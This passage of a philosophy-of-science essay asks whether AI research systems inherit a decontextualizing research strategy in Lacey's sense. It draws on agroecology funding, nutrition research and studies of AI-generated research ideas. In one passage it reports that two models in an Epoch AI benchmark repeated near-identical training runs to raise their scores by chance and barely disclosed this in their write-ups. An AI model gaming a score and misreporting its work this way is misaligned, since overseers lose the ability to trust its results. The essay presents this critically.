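*Money Flows* (2020), a report by the foundation Biovision and the expert panel IPES-Food, classified agricultural research projects for Africa by how far they aimed to redesign farming on agroecological lines. It classed 3% of the projects funded by the Gates Foundation as agroecological and 85% as supporting industrial farming or making it more efficient. Among projects with Swiss funding, 51% had agroecological components. IPES-Food campaigns for agroecology, and the results depend on the report's own classification. For example, a project that reduces pesticide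 use through better timing counts as greater efficiency rather than agroecology.

The Gates Foundation and the Swiss funders could read the same research, so the evidence alone can't explain why they divided their money so differently. Differences in outlook probably contributed, as Lacey's model predicts, but the funders may also have had different tasks or expected different things from farmers. The figures don't show whose judgment was better. Lacey can't object to a funder acting on its values, but he can object that nearly all funders acted on the same ones.

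Profit is enough to explain companies' choices in crop research. Once farmers know to plant one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid rice, nobody has to pay for the idea again. Public funders are therefore the better test of Lacey's explanation.

The Yunnan research received strong support and recognition from public funders and agencies. The Asian Development Bank paid for the project, a leading international institute ran it with Chinese scientists, and *Nature* published the results. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Chinese scientist recognised for rice production breakthrough* (2004), the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization announced that the paper had won first prize for rice agronomy in a worldwide contest. Mew and colleagues attribute the project's rapid progress partly to what researchers in Europe and the United States had already learned from similar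 work on other cereals. The Brazilian government has also supported agroecology. Lacey reports that its agricultural research corporation, Embrapa, backs a group of researchers in the field, and that a presidential decree set up a national policy for agroecology and organic production in 2012.

These cases show that public institutions do not always reject such work, but not that it receives a fair share of support. In a commentary published with the rice paper, the plant pathologist Martin Wolfe asked why farmers did not use mixtures more widely. Lacey quotes Wolfe's suggestion that the method may be "just too simple" and make too little use of high technology, which is close to Lacey's own explanation.

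There are also practical reasons. The farmers in Yunnan harvested by hand, so they could easily keep the two kinds of rice apart, whereas a combine harvester would have mixed them. PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, reports that wheat growers in the American Pacific Northwest avoided this problem by choosing varieties that they could harvest and sell together. It also quotes Christopher Mundt, a co-author of the rice paper, on work with mixtures of barley in Europe and coffee in Colombia. Mixtures therefore spread where harvesting and marketing allow, and differences in harvesting would have mattered less if the low status of simple methods had been the main obstacle.

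Status may still influence policy in other ways. Lacey reports in *As sementes e o conhecimento que elas incorporam* that defenders of the priority and legal protection given to transgenic seed often argue that it embodies scientific knowledge while seed selected by traditional farmers does not. An official who accepted this argument would have a reason, unrelated to results in the field, to fund the engineers. Budget figures can't show how often such reasoning decides funding, because prejudice, habit, commercial interest or a fair judgment of the prospects could each produce the same division of money.

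Agroecological research has produced well-tested knowledge, as Lacey claims, although agroecological farms often yield less than conventional ones. The evidence is weaker for his claim that this research is underfunded because of the value placed on controlling nature. It probably receives less money than its results justify, but training, equipment and the search for profit explain much of the shortfall, and the value placed on control may add little to that explanation.

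### Nutrition research

Chau thinks a similar pattern holds in nutrition. Researchers have long looked for links between one nutrient and one disease, which led to cures for deficiency diseases such as scurvy. The same approach encouraged the sale of vitamin supplements to healthy people, although some supplements increased the risk of cancer or heart failure. Chau wants more research on whole diets, and on how animals, including humans, balance their intake of different nutrients. In one set of experiments, people whose food contained little protein ate more fat and carbohydrate until they had enough protein, which may help to explain obesity where cheap food is low in protein. As in farming, commercial interests favor the dominant strategy, since a company can sell a pill more easily than advice about what to cook. But researchers found some of the harm that supplements do through controlled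 trials of single nutrients, so they used the dominant strategy to correct its own mistake. The protein experiments also relied on measured diets and mathematical models, and became context-sensitive only when researchers connected them with food prices and social class. Chau's example of nutrigenomics, which studies how diet and genes interact, shows that research can deal with very complex systems and still leave out the social setting. In nutrition, the two strategies are often successive stages of one inquiry, and researchers who must choose between them are harder to find than in farming.

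## Whether AI research systems inherit a strategy

Lacey has said very little about artificial intelligence. In Peruzzo Júnior and Lacey's interview of May 2023, he lists AI with genetic manipulation and transgenic crops among the technologies that call for precaution, which may mean delaying their use while researchers study the side effects and the alternatives. He also says that new technologies appear so fast that he sometimes feels overwhelmed, and that he lacks the competence to discuss most of them, especially recent innovations in AI, and at his age lacks the time to acquire it. In calling for precaution, he treats AI as an innovation that people use. He has not analysed it as a way of doing research, so any verdict on AI research systems drawn from his model goes beyond his own use of it.

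An AI research system consists of one or more large language models, which are programs trained on vast quantities of text, connected to tools for searching the literature, running code or planning experiments. Applying Lacey's model to such a system yields three claims:

1. The system works under a strategy, because something in its training or design limits the kinds of theory it proposes and selects the data it uses.
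2. The strategy is a decontextualizing one.
3. The value that people place on controlling natural objects explains why it is.

Each claim could be true without the next. A system that analyses interviews with farmers works under a strategy, but a context-sensitive one. A system that searches for drug molecules works under a decontextualizing strategy even if its builders chose molecules only because a computer can test them quickly.

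Lacey thinks nobody can begin research without a strategy, so a system that does research almost certainly works under one. It is less obvious where the strategy comes from. A health ministry that hires a virologist to study a problem knows what sort of answer to expect, but if it gives the same problem to a general-purpose AI system, it may get a virologist's answer without having decided to ask for one.

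### From goal to result in two systems

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents built on the company's Gemini language model. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) gives its procedure in pseudocode. A scientist supplies a research goal. One agent proposes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third ranks them in a tournament. When the hypotheses stop improving, another agent develops new ones from the top-ranked ones. An agent then writes an overview for the scientist. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), Google's researchers tried the system on biomedical problems, including the search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and tested some of its candidates for that disease in vitro.

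The other system has a narrower purpose. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes agents that improve the ranking of results in a working search service. They repeatedly propose changes, write the code, run it on cloud computers and analyse the outcome, while a human scientist directs them. Human designers had raised the ranking system's score by 0.118%, and the agents then added 0.083%.

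Both systems start from language models whose developers selected the training text, but publishers, funders and scientists had determined over decades how much was written on each subject. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on handing research over to AI agents, argues that English-language, Western and mainstream academic work dominates the training text, and predicts that agents will favour established methods and highly cited papers over regional journals and unorthodox approaches. If Lacey is right about the natural sciences, most of the text about viruses or crop genes also comes from decontextualizing research. But the training text includes anthropology and history too. A strategy in Lacey's sense limits which kinds of hypothesis are considered, whereas training makes a model more likely to produce some kinds without ruling out the others.

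The limits come mainly from the people who set the systems up. A scientist who asks Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat leukaemia has already excluded the question of why some patients see a doctor too late. Her decision is legitimate, and on Lacey's account social values may properly guide it. The company behind the search service likewise decided that its agents should improve the ranking, so the agents can't conclude that users need something else.

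The tools and data, which human researchers also choose, further limit what the systems can learn. Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's candidates can show whether a drug kills leukaemia cells, but not whether a hospital can afford it. The search agents use live data from the service, so they can learn little beyond what it records.

Automatic scoring methods differ in how much they leave to interpretation. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, ran a version of Co-Scientist that ranks hypotheses by novelty, significance, feasibility and testability. None of these criteria excludes a context-sensitive hypothesis, but a language model has to apply them. A claim about cells in a dish is easier to test than a claim about sick pay, so the criteria may favour the claim about cells without anyone intending it. The search agents' score leaves much less to interpretation,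 and the agents have no reason to keep a change that doesn't raise it.

Scoring also determines which ideas the system develops further. Co-Scientist builds new hypotheses from the top-ranked ones in its tournament, so a slight preference in the early rounds can grow. The scientist makes the final choice, but from a list the system has filtered, and she may never learn what it discarded.

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the philosopher of science Emanuele Ratti describes how machine learning can influence research without scientists noticing. Psychiatrists who help build a program for classifying brain scans can choose features that mean something in psychiatry, such as the thickness of the cortex. Newer programs construct their own features, and it's hard to find out whether these correspond to anything a psychiatrist would recognise.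 He thinks scientists still control many other parts of the work, so he disagrees with the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who fears that machines are pushing them out of science. But Ratti thinks using machine learning can commit scientists to methods that affect the aims of their research. In Lacey's terms, a laboratory that adopts a new tool may also adopt a strategy.

So the search agents work under a strategy, and Co-Scientist does once a scientist has given it a goal and decided how to test its answers. The leukaemia research used a decontextualizing strategy. The search service is harder to classify. People's searches are human actions, which Lacey thinks need context-sensitive study, but scoring the ranking with a single number leaves out why people were searching.

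### An agent asked to prevent influenza deaths

An invented case shows how much can depend on the score. A foundation asks an AI research system to reduce influenza deaths in a poor region of four million people, where the disease kills 600 a year. The foundation can score the system's four proposals in two ways. One score measures how strongly a molecule binds to a viral protein, which a computer can estimate quickly. The other estimates how many deaths a proposal would prevent each year.

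| Proposal (all figures invented) | Binding score out of 10 | Assumptions about the region | Deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New antiviral molecule | 9 | 10% of the people who would die reach a clinic in time, the drug saves 60% of them, and it has a 1 in 20 chance of approval | 2 |
| Existing antiviral, kept in village health posts | 6 | A further 30% of the people who would die get treatment in time, and the drug saves 25% of them | 45 |
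| Vaccination on the days when old people collect their pensions | None | It reaches 30% of the people who would die and saves 40% of them | 72 |
| Sick pay for factory and market workers | None | Infections and deaths fall by 10% | 60 |

The new molecule ranks first on the binding score. The score doesn't apply to vaccination or sick pay, so no evidence about either could count in their favor. In effect, whoever chose the score adopted a strategy for the foundation. The score of 9 may be accurate, and scientists could accept impartially that the molecule binds well, but the foundation would have a sound result that saved almost nobody.

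The estimate of deaths doesn't favour one sort of solution in advance. If 80% of the people who would die reached a clinic in time, and the new drug had already won approval, it would prevent 288 deaths a year, more than the other three proposals together. The estimates depend on assumptions about the region, and researchers would have to go there to find out why patients arrive late, when old people come into town, and whether workers would stay at home if someone paid them to. An agent with access only to molecular databases would have to guess, and a broad score based on guesses could mislead the foundation more than a narrow one based on measurements.

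Using deaths as the measure also involves a choice of values. Perhaps only former factory and government employees have pensions, so vaccination on pension days would miss farming families in remote villages. A foundation committed to social justice might then prefer the village health posts, although they would save fewer lives. Lacey's account of neutrality suggests that people with different outlooks, including people from the region, should help choose the measure before anyone runs the system.

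The binding score's great practical advantage is speed. The system could test thousands of molecules in a week and use each result to improve its next guess, while a trial of sick pay would take at least one winter. Anyone who wants to benefit from AI's speed has a reason to prefer scores that a computer can calculate, even without an interest in controlling nature. Speed is therefore a serious rival to control as an explanation.

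### Narrower topics and similar ideas

The largest study of AI in the natural sciences so far is by Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise research using AI and used it to identify 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. The model's classifications agreed closely with those of human experts. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

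Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of research by placing each paper in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lay close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its farthest member. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for papers using AI than for other papers. This difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular topic without building on each other's results.

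This is evidence of narrowing, but not of a particular strategy. Physicists could study many topics and still decontextualize all of them. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning that sorts and predicts data, and most of the papers predate agents that propose research. The study also acknowledges that it can't fully establish that AI caused the effects.

Their analysis of possible causes found that a topic's funding priority was almost unrelated to how much scientists used AI on it, while the amount of data available mattered a good deal. This counts against the simplest version of Lacey's explanation, in which funders' priorities steer the use of AI. Someone applying his model could reply that data are plentiful where earlier funders paid for instruments and databases, which is why there are huge collections of protein sequences and few records of why patients miss appointments.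 That may well be true, but the effect would be the same whether or not those funders valued control. It resembles the way existing equipment and training favour genetic engineering over agroecology.

Tang and Yang compared research ideas generated by language models with papers by human scientists. They used five language models and five ways of prompting or organising agents to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, starting each idea from five published papers. Within an area, the ideas were on average 7.5% closer together than the human papers were. They also stayed nearer to the five starting papers than later human work citing those papers did, even though the instructions asked for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Using different models didn't add much variety, because their ideas overlapped. However, four of the five models were fairly small, and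 starting from only five papers may have kept the ideas close to those papers.

For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified earlier work that had probably inspired each one. They gave that work to nine language models and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, classified the human and machine ideas by motivation and method. The main motivation was to connect separate lines of research in 12.1% of the human ideas and in 47.1% to 64.2% of the machine ideas, depending on the model. The main method was to combine or unify existing approaches in 5.1% of the human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the machine ideas.

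This is closer to Lacey's notion of a strategy, since it concerns the kinds of explanation and contribution that a source keeps producing. But the prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which may have encouraged them to make connections. A habit of connecting literatures might even suit context-sensitive research, which often has to combine fields such as virology and economics. Chen and colleagues did not classify ideas by whether they referred to a social or ecological setting, so their results do not show whether the models' strategies were decontextualizing.

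The most recent study, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also shows that instructions make a difference. The researchers had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, using only literature published up to the end of 2025, and compared these with human researchers' 2026 papers in the same areas. The proposals matched the ideas in the human papers at only 18% of the rate at which those papers matched one another. Assigning each agent a topic could make a group of agents read much more widely. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, working on machine-learning systems, it raised the diversity of the cited literature from 13 to 31 on a scale of 100. Assigning topics hardly changed how closely the citations matched those of human papers.

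A benchmark of this kind rewards a system for resembling the human community, including whatever strategy that community has adopted, so a good proposal under a neglected strategy would count as a miss. Zhong and colleagues tried to check for this by having experts review proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. That is fair evidence that they were weak, although experts trained under a field's usual strategy may not be the best judges of work outside it.

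### What machine-learning researchers value

Machine-learning researchers devise many of the scores that developers use to train and test AI systems, so the researchers' values bear on the claim about control. The best-known study of those values is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Abeba Birhane and colleagues. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, the team took 100 highly cited papers that two leading conferences published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and noted the values expressed in more than 3,500 sentences. Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers and reached substantial agreement. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which used the first version of the study, reports that the most common value was performance, which 87% of the papers upheld.

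In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues extended the method to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They defined ten values and used word lists to detect them automatically. Abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, novelty and a method's ability to work in new cases. Abstracts in interdisciplinary fields, such as computational biology and human-computer interaction, were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention efficiency or novelty.

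Neither study establishes that control explains the choice of strategy. Good performance on a standard test can indicate predictive power, which Lacey counts as a cognitive value, or it can indicate that a product will work. A researcher who reports better performance may care about either. Authors also use abstracts to advertise their work, so abstracts are better evidence of what the field rewards than of why anyone chose a research problem.

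Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, come closer to Lacey, though they use different terms. They argue that types of model, such as deep learning, organise research in the field and that social and political values influence which type becomes dominant. If an emphasis on performance makes one type dominant, researchers then look for problems on which it performs well. For deep learning, these are often problems with large datasets, which fits Hao and colleagues' finding. Research and values reinforce each other here in the way Lacey describes, but the value involved is performance on tests, which is not quite the same as control over natural objects.

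### Why tests of ability reveal little

Tests of how well AI systems do research may reveal little about the systems' own strategies, because the testers usually choose the strategy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) summarises one such test, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised processors to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

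Epoch had fixed the problem, the method to beat and the measure of success. The result shows that the two models were poor at inventing such a technique, but not whether they would have chosen to study something else. One finding does bear on Lacey's account of accepting theories, though not of adopting strategies. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would improve their scores, and their write-ups mentioned this only in passing or not at all. An agent that aims at a score may report results that do not deserve acceptance, so other people have to check them to satisfy impartiality.

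*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that gave agents more freedom. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers and had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer them. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments.

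Both reviewers noticed that the agents' early hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own first approaches. People and agents who share a strategy would probably start in similar places, so this is some evidence that the agents had absorbed the field's idea of a promising answer. The evidence is weak because there were only two cases. The human authors had also formulated both questions, which were so specific to machine learning that they may have left little room for another strategy.

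*Into the Unknown* (2026), another recent benchmark, leaves even less to the agent. It takes the direction of research from an existing paper, so it tests only whether the agent can carry the research out. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five runs in which the agent posed its own question, which is closer to what a test of strategy requires. But reviewers judged the resulting papers partly on whether a workshop or a leading venue in each paper's field would accept them, so an agent with an unusual strategy could lose marks for good work.

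### Whether AI could widen research instead

A language model's training text includes ecology, sociology and medical anthropology, and its user can tell it which of them to draw on. A virologist would need long training to work as an anthropologist, but a model can approach influenza as either within an hour. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that a model is easy to redirect, at least in how widely it reads.

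There is also some evidence of variety in fields where context-sensitive research is normal. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examines agents that carry out whole empirical studies. It addresses the common prediction that researchers who rely on the same few models will make increasingly similar choices, which had not been directly tested for such agents. Its title describes the agents as methodologically diverse but "interpretively vulnerable". *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research that adopts AI tends to be more novel and to receive more citations, though the effect depends heavily on how researchers use it. These are associations, and they may arise because inventive researchers take up AI sooner.

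The effects of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, are clearer. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins whose structure nobody knew before AlphaFold with proteins that already had a known structure. Basic research on the first group grew by 15 to 40% relative to the second, so the program drew scientists towards neglected proteins. Early drug development had not shifted towards these proteins. This is good evidence against the idea that AI always narrows the range of topics. But biologists who study a neglected protein through its predicted structure are still working under a decontextualizing strategy. The range of research topics can therefore grow or shrink without any change of strategy.

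AI may help context-sensitive research most by making it cheaper. Such research often involves transcribing and translating interviews, reading clinic records that aren't in a standard form, and combining findings from several disciplines. A language model can do much of this work. In the influenza example, a small team could interview a few hundred families in their own languages and sort the answers in days. Someone would still have to travel to the villages and earn people's trust, and a model trained mostly on English text might misinterpret what people said.

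Decontextualizing research would also become easier, perhaps more so than context-sensitive research, because a computer can score much of it without waiting for people's answers. AI could therefore increase the amount of context-sensitive research while reducing its share of the total. That share matters on Lacey's account because neutrality concerns the balance of scientific knowledge as a whole.

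Being able to instruct a model to change strategy also helps only people who know there is a choice. If scientists treat their field's strategy as settled and build that assumption into their instructions and scores, an AI system will work within that strategy very efficiently. The same system could suggest rival explanations that nobody has developed, which would allow more severe tests of theories, but only if someone asks it to look beyond the usual kinds of explanation.

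### An experiment to decide between the views

Researchers could find out where an AI system's strategy comes from by changing one part of its setting at a time. They would need perhaps twenty practical problems like the influenza one, including crop diseases and malnutrition. For each problem, other researchers should recently have tested both a laboratory-based remedy and a social or ecological one, and the system should have no access to the results. The experimenters would use the same language model throughout and vary three things:

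- **Instructions.** Some would simply state the problem, and others would also ask the system to consider how the people affected live and work.
- **Score.** In some runs the system would aim at a laboratory measure, and in others at an estimate of practical benefit.
- **Data and tools.** Some runs would have only laboratory databases, and others would also have surveys, interviews and records from clinics or farms.

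These choices give eight combinations. Running each combination fifty times on each of twenty problems would produce 8,000 proposals, far fewer than Tang and Yang analysed. Human scientists from the natural and social sciences would work on the same problems with the plain instructions and all the data. Judges who didn't know the source of a proposal would then decide whether its explanation depended on the social or ecological setting. Each proposal should have several judges with different value outlooks, because Lacey's definitions leave borderline cases.

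If the system mostly proposed decontextualizing research even with plain instructions, the practical score and all the data, and did so more often than the human scientists, that would be strong evidence that it inherits a strategy from its training. If its proposals changed when the experimenters changed the score or the data, the people who set it up would be supplying the strategy. If it proposed a reasonable mixture of decontextualizing and other research with plain instructions, that would support the view that AI could widen research. Repeating the experiment with several models would show whether the result holds beyond one company's product.

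None of this would test the claim about control, which concerns people's reasons. To test that, the experimenters could offer companies, charities and public agencies two ready-made scores for the same problem, one based on laboratory measures and the other on practical benefit. The two would have to be equally cheap, fast and accurate, to remove the advantage laboratory scores now have. If organisations that had used laboratory scores switched, convenience would explain most of their earlier choice. If public agencies switched but companies kept the laboratory scores because molecules can be patented, the explanation would be profit. Lacey's explanation would gain support if public agencies with nothing to sell also kept the laboratory scores. Interviews would then have to establish whether they valued control for its own sake or just believed that only laboratory results are scientific.

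The experimenters should also test the best proposals of each kind in a few places. A system that readily suggests sick pay or vaccination on pension days is better than one that suggests only new molecules if its suggestions prevent more deaths.
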